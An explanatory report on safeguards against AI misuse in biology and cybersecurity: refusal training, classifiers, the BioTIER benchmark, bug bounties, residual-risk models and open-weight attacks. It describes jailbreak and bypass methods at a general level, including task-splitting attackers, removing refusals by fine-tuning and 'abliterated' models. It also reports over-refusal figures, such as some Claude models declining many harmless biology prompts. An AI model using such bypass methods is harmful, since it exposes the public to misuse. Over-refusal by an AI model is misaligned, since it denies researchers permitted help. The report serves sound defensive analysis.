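After learning from examples of good refusals and answers, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own replies and a grading model scores them. Replies score high for refusing harmful requests and low for refusing harmless ones. OpenAI has also split its safety policy into separate clauses and graded replies against each one, which gives more precise feedback than a single score.

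With these methods, the model has to infer the policy from the examples and scores. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach its o1 and o3 models the policy directly. OpenAI gave a reasoning model each request together with the written policy and told it to consult the policy. Another model filtered out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trained on the requests, reasoning and answers without the policy text, so the model learned to recall and apply the rules without being shown them.

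The model still had to choose between answering and refusing, and it could choose badly. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, for example, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 twice for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was blunter. The answer would have been equally dangerous both times, but o3 had learned to judge the apparent intent of the request.

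### Training for a safe answer

Yuan and colleagues propose safe completions, a training method that grades the model's answer instead. It was used in GPT-5 in August 2025. The model learns three kinds of reply: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail when the topic is restricted, and a refusal with an explanation and safer alternatives when even a partial answer would be harmful.

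During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the reply's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness on the same scale, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A reply can count as helpful either because it does what the user asked or because it offers a useful alternative. The table applies the formula to four possible replies to a question about a risky laboratory procedure, with invented scores.

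| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same explanation with some borderline details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The full protocol gets no reward and the bare refusal gets very little, so training pushes the model towards a useful explanation. But the reply with borderline details gets slightly more reward than the fully safe one. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible within strict safety limits, but because the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, the model can increase it by giving up a little safety for more helpfulness. For dangerous biology, the method therefore depends on the safety grader giving a score near 0 to any reply that contains a detail that matters.

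OpenAI also rewrote the policy behind the safety score. The criterion used to be whether a user sought advice on wrongdoing, and is now whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, for example by providing instructions, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model's safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

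GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers to the biology prompts than o3, and 14.7% of those were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the controlled safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. GPT-5 scored 90% and o3 scored 85%. The reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy, so some of the remaining 10% may be replies that OpenAI would allow. A determined attacker would try harder than the ordinary users who wrote these prompts.

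### What changes when a model nears a threshold

In June 2025, OpenAI expected its next models to reach High capability in biology and described how it was changing their training. The models would still refuse explicit requests for help with weapons. The new training would have them give only high-level information on dual-use subjects such as virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering, and withhold step-by-step instructions and help with failed lab work.

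The limit on troubleshooting help is aimed at beginners, who need it most. An experienced virologist can use a general explanation and fill in the rest. The limit also withholds troubleshooting help from legitimate students who need it.

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviews code for security and patches flaws, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attack on a flaw works. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply stricter refusals to risky accounts, so the same weights can refuse different things for different users.

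Models still have difficulty judging how much detail is too much. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes gave too much technical background at the start of a conversation, before the user's intent was clear. In some tests, the summary of its reasoning contained sensitive material that the model left out of its final answer. Checking whether the training worked therefore means reading everything a user can see, including the summaries.

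OpenAI tests its refusal training with the classifiers and other system-level safeguards switched off. It tested Astra on attacks generated by other AI models and on difficult conversations based on real traffic, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. In one set of tests, half of the attacks came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, to check whether Astra had learned something more general than recognising familiar attacks. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on these tests, and fewer unnecessary refusals than in its previous models.

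### Two error rates

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so developers also measure how often it refuses harmless ones. Anthropic's standard test covers 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. With no safeguards beyond its training, Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of the harmless requests. It responded safely to 97% of the harmful ones, sometimes by redirecting the user instead of flatly refusing.

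Without retraining a model, a developer can change how often it gives harmful replies and how often it refuses harmless requests. Fable 5 on its own gave harmful replies to about 3.1% of harmful requests and refused 0.01% of harmless ones. When Anthropic added the standing instructions used in its chat app, harmful replies fell to about 1.5% and refusals of harmless requests rose to 0.49%. This is a good trade for most users because both rates stay low.

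Models that refuse more toxic requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, found a strong correlation between the two across 32 models. FalseReject, a collection of training and test examples, showed that developers can weaken this link by training a model to reason through sensitive requests in a structured way. Neither focuses on biology, where useful and dangerous information are unusually hard to separate.

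### A benchmark for biology refusals

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measure both errors in biology. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse these for almost everyone.
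- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern has 149 prompts on subjects such as general methods of virus engineering. Models should answer these only for verified researchers.
- Related Biology has 144 prompts on harmless subjects, including general questions about risky topics. Models should always answer these.

The first two tiers make up the "refuse" score and the third makes up the "permit" score. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. Three small AI models then judged by majority vote whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. A reply that did counted as an answer, even if it included warnings. A reply that gave only general information counted as a refusal, so a safe completion can score as well as a flat "no" on the hazardous prompts.

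The table shows each developer's highest refuse score in the first runs, and the permit score of the model or models with that score.

| Developer | Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| OpenAI | o3-pro | 76.1% | 95–98% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% | 98–100% |
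| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | 33.4% | 98–100% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7 Max | 30–33% | 98–100% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | Under 30% | 95–100% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | Under 30% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Under 30% | 98–100% |
| Mistral | Three models | 9–10% | 98–100% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest score, 5.6%. Most models almost never refused a harmless prompt, but the strictest Claude models often did, mainly on questions close to the boundary. They were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

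How often a model refuses harmless requests depends heavily on the prompts used to test it. Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's own broad test but 23.7% of those in BioTIER. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's test covers 16 policy areas and few of its requests come close to dangerous biology. The BioTIER figure is therefore much more informative for a virologist.

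The refuse score also combines two kinds of mistake. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered all 149 dual-use ones would score 63%. Another model could get the same score while answering more than a third of the most dangerous prompts. The second model would be far worse, so the two tiers of prompts need separate scores.

Marshall and colleagues found one theme, whose name they keep secret, on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt. Prompts on this theme made up over 40% of the hazardous prompts that each of the four strictest models answered. A single overall score would have hidden this gap, which a developer could close with training or a classifier aimed at that theme.

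BioTIER doesn't measure whether an answer is accurate or useful to an attacker. It also uses single English questions without jailbreaks, so a high refuse score shows that a model recognises dangerous topics, but not that it would keep refusing a determined user.

### Scores that move after release

BioTIER tests the service that users get and counts a block by a classifier as a refusal. This makes the scores realistic, but they can't show how much of the result comes from the model's own training.

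When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. All of Gemini's refusals had originally come from the model's replies, but by July nearly all were blocks by the surrounding system, so Google had probably added or tightened a classifier. Gemini's permit score moved by no more than about two points, which shows that a developer can sometimes block many more dangerous questions while still answering almost as many harmless ones.

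SecureBio, which developed the benchmark, began running it regularly in October. Most models' scores held steady until early November. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception on harmless prompts, with its permit score rising from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November. Its refuse score stayed near 99%. Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80%.

SecureBio traced both changes to blocks by the system around the model. The rise for Opus 5.5 is therefore evidence that Anthropic made its classifiers more precise, but it is weak evidence about refusal training. Even after the improvement, Opus 5.5 failed to answer 43% of the harmless prompts, compared with about 24% for the strictest Claude model in the earlier runs.

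### Training the model or adding a classifier

Once refusal training is finished, it adds no computing power to each reply, while a classifier uses some on every exchange, though perhaps only about 1% of what the model itself uses. But refusal training can also change the model's behaviour in other areas, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

A well-trained model can respond more precisely, explaining how a vaccine works while leaving out how to grow the virus. It can also take the whole conversation into account. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each request as an ordinary technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what its earlier answers already provided when combined.

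Developers can grant exemptions more easily with classifiers than with refusal training, because they can switch off a classifier for a vetted laboratory, while trained refusals stay in the model's weights. Astra's adjustable boundary narrows this difference, but OpenAI describes the adjustment only as a way to make the model stricter.

Developers can also update a classifier faster than they can fix faults in the model's own judgement. Anthropic improved Fable 5's biology classifier two months after release without replacing the model. Before release, it had also found that the model gave overly specific advice about taking illegal drugs. It changed the standing instructions in its chat app and left correcting the training to future models. Customers who use the model through their own software don't get those instructions and would have to write similar ones themselves.

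The largest difference is in how well models resist determined users. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only model and had it try to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker could split a task into pieces and start again after a refusal. It got Claude Opus 4.6, which had refusal training but no classifier to block cyber requests, to complete most of the tasks. The attacker succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 73% with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, which had lighter cyber safeguards.

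These models also differ in their training, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers. But Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so a lack of ability can't explain Fable 5's result. The attacker could reliably get around refusals, and the much stricter classifiers probably account for most of the drop.

Repeated attacks are a particular problem for refusal training. If a model resists each attack 99% of the time and the attacks are independent, it has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. OpenAI therefore also reports how often a model resists every attack in a series. Classifiers face repeated attacks too, but their flags can alert the developer to an account that keeps attacking.

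The weakness of refusal training comes partly from what the model learns. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive replies, cites research that refusals often depend on surface features of a request. Safe completions and training against simulated attackers should reduce this dependence, but neither prevents someone who has the model's weights from training the refusals away.

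### When refusal training is enough

Developers can accept these weaknesses in refusal training when a model is below a capability threshold, because a successful jailbreak gives the attacker little that an internet search wouldn't. Once a model is above the threshold, a jailbreak could give an attacker the expertise they lack to build a weapon.

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections and Claude Sonnet 4 without them. On BioTIER, Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the hazardous prompts, while Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute such gaps within the Claude family to the ASL-3 protections.

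For models treated as over the threshold, refusal training becomes one of several layers of safeguards. NTI lists four for ChatGPT agent: refusal training, automated monitoring, action against accounts that break the rules, and rapid repair of new weaknesses. Refusal training still turns away casual misuse, limits the detail in answers that a classifier might miss, and remains in place if a classifier fails.

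Developers sometimes add safeguards beyond refusal training before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI put early versions of its full set of biology safeguards on o3, which it rated below High, and used the experience to improve them. Adding safeguards early also protects against mistakes in the capability evaluation. If a developer wrongly places a model below the threshold and relies on refusals alone, nothing else stops a user who gets past them.

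## How is it shown that the safeguards match the capability?

To find out how much of a model's dangerous ability an attacker can still use, a developer has to test the model again with its safeguards on.

### Repeating the capability tests

The easiest method is to rerun the capability tests on the protected system. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's cyber tests, and the model made no progress, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. One of Anthropic's outside partners made a limited attempt to evade them, sending single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, developing exploits or avoiding detection, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of them. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop an attacker who copies a jailbreak from the internet, but weak evidence that they stop one who invents a new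 jailbreak or keeps trying for days.

A 2025 trial measured what people could achieve after a safeguard had failed. Anthropic gave 24 people with a scientific background, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert had found. The group with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, although it had an extra day because of technical problems.

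The jailbreak got the model to answer, but the answers were too poor to help much. Anthropic warns against assuming the same of other jailbreaks, and a trial with groups of eight could miss a moderate benefit. Still, this design comes closest to measuring what a developer needs to know, because capability thresholds are about uplift and the trial measured uplift on the protected system.

### Paying people to break in

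A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who report a weakness. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons classifiers, with higher rewards for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers.

It also held a public challenge, in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons and received feedback on each attempt. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. These four took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even after solving seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last. On average, the successful answers contained about 70% as many key details as an unprotected model's, though the testers had no reason to keep working on an answer once it had passed. In an earlier exercise with 405 invited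 testers, an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

The number that matters depends on the threat, because someone who needs a long series of answers resembles the four, while someone who needs only one answer resembles the 339.

Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Professional red-teaming organisations also found none on long agentic tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, concludes that the institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. An hour of the institute's time may therefore be worth many hours of an average bounty hunter's, and a total that combines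 them means little.

### What a thousand hours of failure can prove

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. If that rate were 3 per 1,000 hours, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Finding none in 1,000 hours therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 330 hours. Tern, the fictional company whose red team found none in 300 hours, can rule out only rates above one per 100 hours.

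Far more people try to jailbreak a model after release than during testing. If 1,000 users each spent an hour a month trying to jailbreak Fable 5 and found one universal jailbreak per 330 hours, they would find about three a month. The figure would be lower because most users are less skilled than the testers, but one skilled user could publish a method that everyone else can copy.

The count also includes only what the testers looked for, so it can miss a narrower failure, such as the one Amazon researchers reported soon after Fable 5's launch.

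A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, since a single bypass shows that a safeguard can fail. A failed attack shows only that the testers' methods do not work easily on the version they tested. Anthropic claims no more than this, saying that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Whether the safeguards are adequate therefore depends as much on how quickly Anthropic notices a jailbreak as on how hard it is for attackers to find one.

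### The argument for the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had already reasoned this way in its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, which it wrote to justify releasing models it could not rule out as dangerous. The main argument has seven steps:

1. Being robust to persistent misuse means identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone get a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. It does not mean stopping every conceivable attack.
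2. A beginner would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months.
3. Such a person therefore needs a jailbreak that works on most questions in the field and leaves the answers detailed and correct.
4. Red-teaming indicates that these jailbreaks are hard to find, and that the ones people do find usually make the answers worse.
5. If one appears, Anthropic will probably notice. It has the bug bounty, contractors who watch public forums and black markets, and classifiers that search past traffic more thoroughly than the real-time ones can.
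6. Anthropic can often fix the weakness in 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers. A fundamental flaw could take weeks or months.
7. Highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will therefore exist on no more than about one day in every five to ten.

Anthropic considered six other routes and judged each less likely. An attacker could find a private jailbreak, buy one, abuse a trusted user's exemption, steal the model's weights, use weights that someone else had stolen and released, or piece together help from questions that look harmless.

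The argument is weakest at step 2. One day in five to ten is 37 to 73 days a year. That would lock out a person who needs steady advice most of the time, but it wouldn't stop a person who could collect every answer on one open day. Anthropic admits it has no confident view on how likely this is, and it provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis. thezvi objects that an attacker may be stuck on a single problem, which one conversation could solve. Anthropic's assumption is plausible for a beginner, who often learns what to ask only when an experiment fails, but less so for a trained team that lacks one piece of knowledge.

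Step 4 relied on tests of earlier classifiers, since the public challenge did not use the ones Anthropic deployed. To compare the two sets, the company replayed attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The new system is therefore probably no weaker against old attacks, but a replay can't test it against new ones. Anthropic gives no calculation for the estimate in step 7.

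### Turning red-team hours into a risk estimate

The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* does make the calculation. It first has specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to a weapon. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the protected model, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). For each tester, this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

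The developer leaves testers' accounts open, because banning them would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. It adds the time an attacker would lose from a ban to the tester's total. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get new accounts.

The next step converts hours into risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after spending time t. Then:

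risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once with a success curve for people who have no AI assistant, and once with a curve for people who have the protected one. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. Nobody can measure the second curve directly, so the developer derives it from the curve for the unprotected model:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

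Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a person makes per day, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose someone with the unprotected model makes 2 requests a day and has a 3% chance of success after 80 requests, or 40 days. If evading the safeguards for those 80 requests takes another 50 days, they reach 3% only after 90 days. The safeguards reduce risk because some people will give up before then.

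The developer keeps testing after release and allows itself one month to respond if the estimated risk is on course to exceed its limit. To check whether a month is short enough, it simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. In the published simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because weapons projects take time even with full help from the model. The simulation's inputs are only illustrative, and the reasoning fails for attacks that need few requests or can happen within days. How to make such a case for fast attacks remains open.

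### A small example of residual risk

Tern could use a simpler version that also includes the speed of detection. Suppose 20 people a year seriously attempt the attack in its threat model, and unrestricted help from Tern 4 would raise each person's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Releasing the model without safeguards would then add 0.4 successful attacks a year (20 × 0.02), or one every two and a half years.

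With the safeguards on, an attacker needs a working bypass for 60 days in total and has to find a new one each time Tern closes the last. The total hours required are the hours needed to find each bypass, multiplied by 60 and divided by the number of days each one lasts. Suppose only 2 of the 20 people are skilled enough to find a bypass. Of people that skilled, 80% would spend at least 50 hours finding bypasses, 60% would spend at least 100, and 10% would spend at least 600.

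| Situation | Hours to find a bypass | Days until Tern closes it | Capable attackers | Total hours needed | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 2 | 100 | 0.024 |
| Slower detection | 50 | 60 | 2 | 50 | 0.032 |
| Faster detection | 50 | 5 | 2 | 600 | 0.004 |
| Stronger classifier | 300 | 30 | 2 | 600 | 0.004 |
| All 20 people learn to find bypasses | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 0.24 |

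The residual risk starts at one added attack in about 42 years. Tern can reduce it to one in 250 years either by closing bypasses six times as fast or by making them six times as hard to find. If the necessary skill spreads, the risk rises tenfold even though the classifier is just as strong.

An attacker might also buy a bypass. The amateur in the example safety case has less than $30,000, and could afford only one bypass if it cost $26,000, Anthropic's top reward. That bypass would provide all the help needed if it lasted 60 days, but not if Tern closed it after 30 days.

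Tern can measure two of these inputs, at least roughly. Red-teaming gives the hours per bypass, and drills and past incidents give the time to close one. The rest are guesses: how many people try, how many have the skill, how long they would persist, and how much the model would help them. If 200 people a year tried instead of 20, and the same share had the skill, every result in the table would be ten times as high.

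*An Example Safety Case* calls its own, more detailed version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. This kind of model is more useful for comparing safeguards than for stating how safe a product is. A wrong guess about how many people try changes every row of the table by the same factor, so Tern can still see that faster detection reduces risk as much as a stronger classifier. But Tern can't tell from the table whether the figure of one attack in 42 years is accurate, or whether that rate would be acceptable.

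### What developers learn after release

How long a developer keeps its logs limits what it can find in them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic finished an internal report in April 2026 on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. In June, it began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' platforms. It promises to log all staff access to these records, to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on them. The 30-day period is a compromise with privacy. If a weapons project takes months, as Anthropic expects, the company will often have deleted the records of the early work by the time the later work looks suspicious.

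Investigators can use what they find to improve the safeguards. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous users. Retraining a classifier against a new jailbreak takes only hours, but the company may need days longer to deploy the retrained classifier.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, contains Anthropic's most detailed published evidence on biology. The company's investigators searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversarial countries and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic described five cases in detail but did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

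In two of the cases, the classifiers worked as Anthropic had designed them to. In one, they blocked requests for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. In the other, a researcher was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work, the researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help.

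In the other three cases, the classifiers let the work through. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus. Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins. Anthropic had built these classifiers to keep beginners away from known weapons, but the toxin work was advanced and involved new compounds with plausible medical uses.

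Red-teaming would not have produced this evidence, because red-teamers test the boundary a developer has drawn, and these cases raise doubts about whether Anthropic drew it in the right place. None of the biological cases involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models, which have broader restrictions. This is encouraging but weak evidence that those restrictions work, because investigators can count only the misuse they find.

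### When a safeguard is switched off

Every calculation so far assumes that the safeguards are running, but Anthropic's biology classifiers were not always running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that the company disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from the about 50,000 contractors who give feedback on its models. The fault also stopped the system from recording flagged exchanges for review.

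Anthropic later had a model search all the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations they reviewed were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But it also thinks similar undiscovered problems are now more likely, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

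The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic published its argument for the ASL-3 safeguards. The company had considered stolen weights, black markets and abuse of trusted access, but not its own feedback platforms. Red-teaming the public product would not have found the problem. A developer also needs to check regularly that each safeguard is active on every route to the model, and on this evidence those checks are at least as important as looking for jailbreaks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ordered an outside review of the August report but did not.

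### Amateurs and states

The ASL-3 argument and the example safety case both concern amateurs and rely on limits of time, money and skill that a state does not have. In Tern's example, needing 600 hours deters nine in ten capable amateurs. A government team of 20 people working full-time could put in those hours in less than a week, and would have no reason to publish what it found.

Anthropic's cases suggest that such users can be persistent. After the company banned the accounts behind the chikungunya requests, the operator of the platform the researchers used was back within days. The operator also changed the platform to use other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's safeguards still kept these researchers from using its better models for the blocked work, but they did not stop the research, and one company can't control what its competitors'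 models will answer.

States may have less to gain from a model than amateurs do. Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups could already make known weapons, so AI would mainly help them make novel ones. thezvi doubts that the distinction matters that much, because making a feasible project much easier can also increase the danger.

Estimates of the risk from novel weapons are even less certain than estimates of the risk from amateurs. According to thezvi, Anthropic guesses that each well-resourced actor has a 1–10% chance of attempting to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19, that each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and that a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of being used per decade. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500, a 400-fold range that is too wide to show whether a safeguard is strong enough.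 thezvi considers several of the inputs too low, especially the chance of an accidental release.

Anthropic concludes from its five cases that a classifier alone cannot both allow beneficial research in advanced biology and prevent harm. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is trusted access, supported by records of use. This would make access harder for a state laboratory, which would have to pass a review or steal an approved account. But some of the researchers in these cases worked at credible institutions on projects with plausible medical aims, and might have passed a review.

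## What can be done when the model's weights are published?

Tern could patch its classifier within days because every customer used Tern 4 on Tern's own servers. If Tern had published the weights, anyone could have downloaded the model, run it without the classifiers, log review or identity checks, and trained it to stop refusing requests. Developers call a model with published weights open-weight.

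Removing refusals takes little effort. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" on the open models it tested. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals someone has removed. A developer can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone switch to it or delete the old one.

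*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that fine-tuning can undo the safety training of closed models too. It cites an experiment in which ten hostile examples, costing less than $0.20, did this to a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, run classifiers on the resulting model and shut the service down, and it can do none of this when someone fine-tunes their own copy of the weights.

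Developers usually measure a model's capabilities and then add safeguards to match. This approach fails when the weights are published, because most safeguards are no longer effective. The developer has to ask how dangerous the model would be without any safeguards, after an attacker has trained it further.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

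The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web as it reasoned and to find errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

The hostile training clearly raised the biology scores, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the rest. On four further tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with web access. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.

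In cybersecurity, the training made almost no difference. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and every model tested, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless it got hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and practice at hacking didn't fix that. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many tries would be feasible for an attacker searching downloaded software for flaws, but not for one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network.

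OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases the decision to release the weights on two questions. The first was whether attackers could train the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most tests, so OpenAI published the weights.

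This was a much better test than counting refusals, which was the usual practice for open models. The comparison with rivals was also cautious, because OpenAI gave the other open models no hostile training, which probably underestimated them. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High becomes less secure over time, because an attacker in 2027 can use the methods of 2027 on the same weights. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try training the model on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out. The margin was small too, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss.

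### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's training text. They had a language model compile a list of terms from papers on dual-use biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training collection contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged using the list, over 8% of the collection.

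They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by methods applied after training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best of those later protections fail within several hundred steps when outsiders attack them.

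O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for ten thousand steps, which took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power is hardly an obstacle. Getting good training data might be. The attack used a public collection of fairly harmless papers, and building that collection and its tests had cost more than $200,000. An attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need experts to gather it. This could stop an amateur working alone, but probably not the well-funded team in Anthropic's CB-2 threat model.

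The durability figures also depend on how hard the researchers tried to undo the safeguard. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during training, cites evidence that stronger attack settings can greatly reduce previously reported resistance. An attacker who has the withheld data may be able to undo the filtering completely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that predict how proteins behave. Training a filtered model on a mixture that included viral proteins closed part of the gap that filtering had left in its predictions about viruses. When the researchers retrained the model on all the withheld data before this step, no measurable gap remained.

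### What filtering costs

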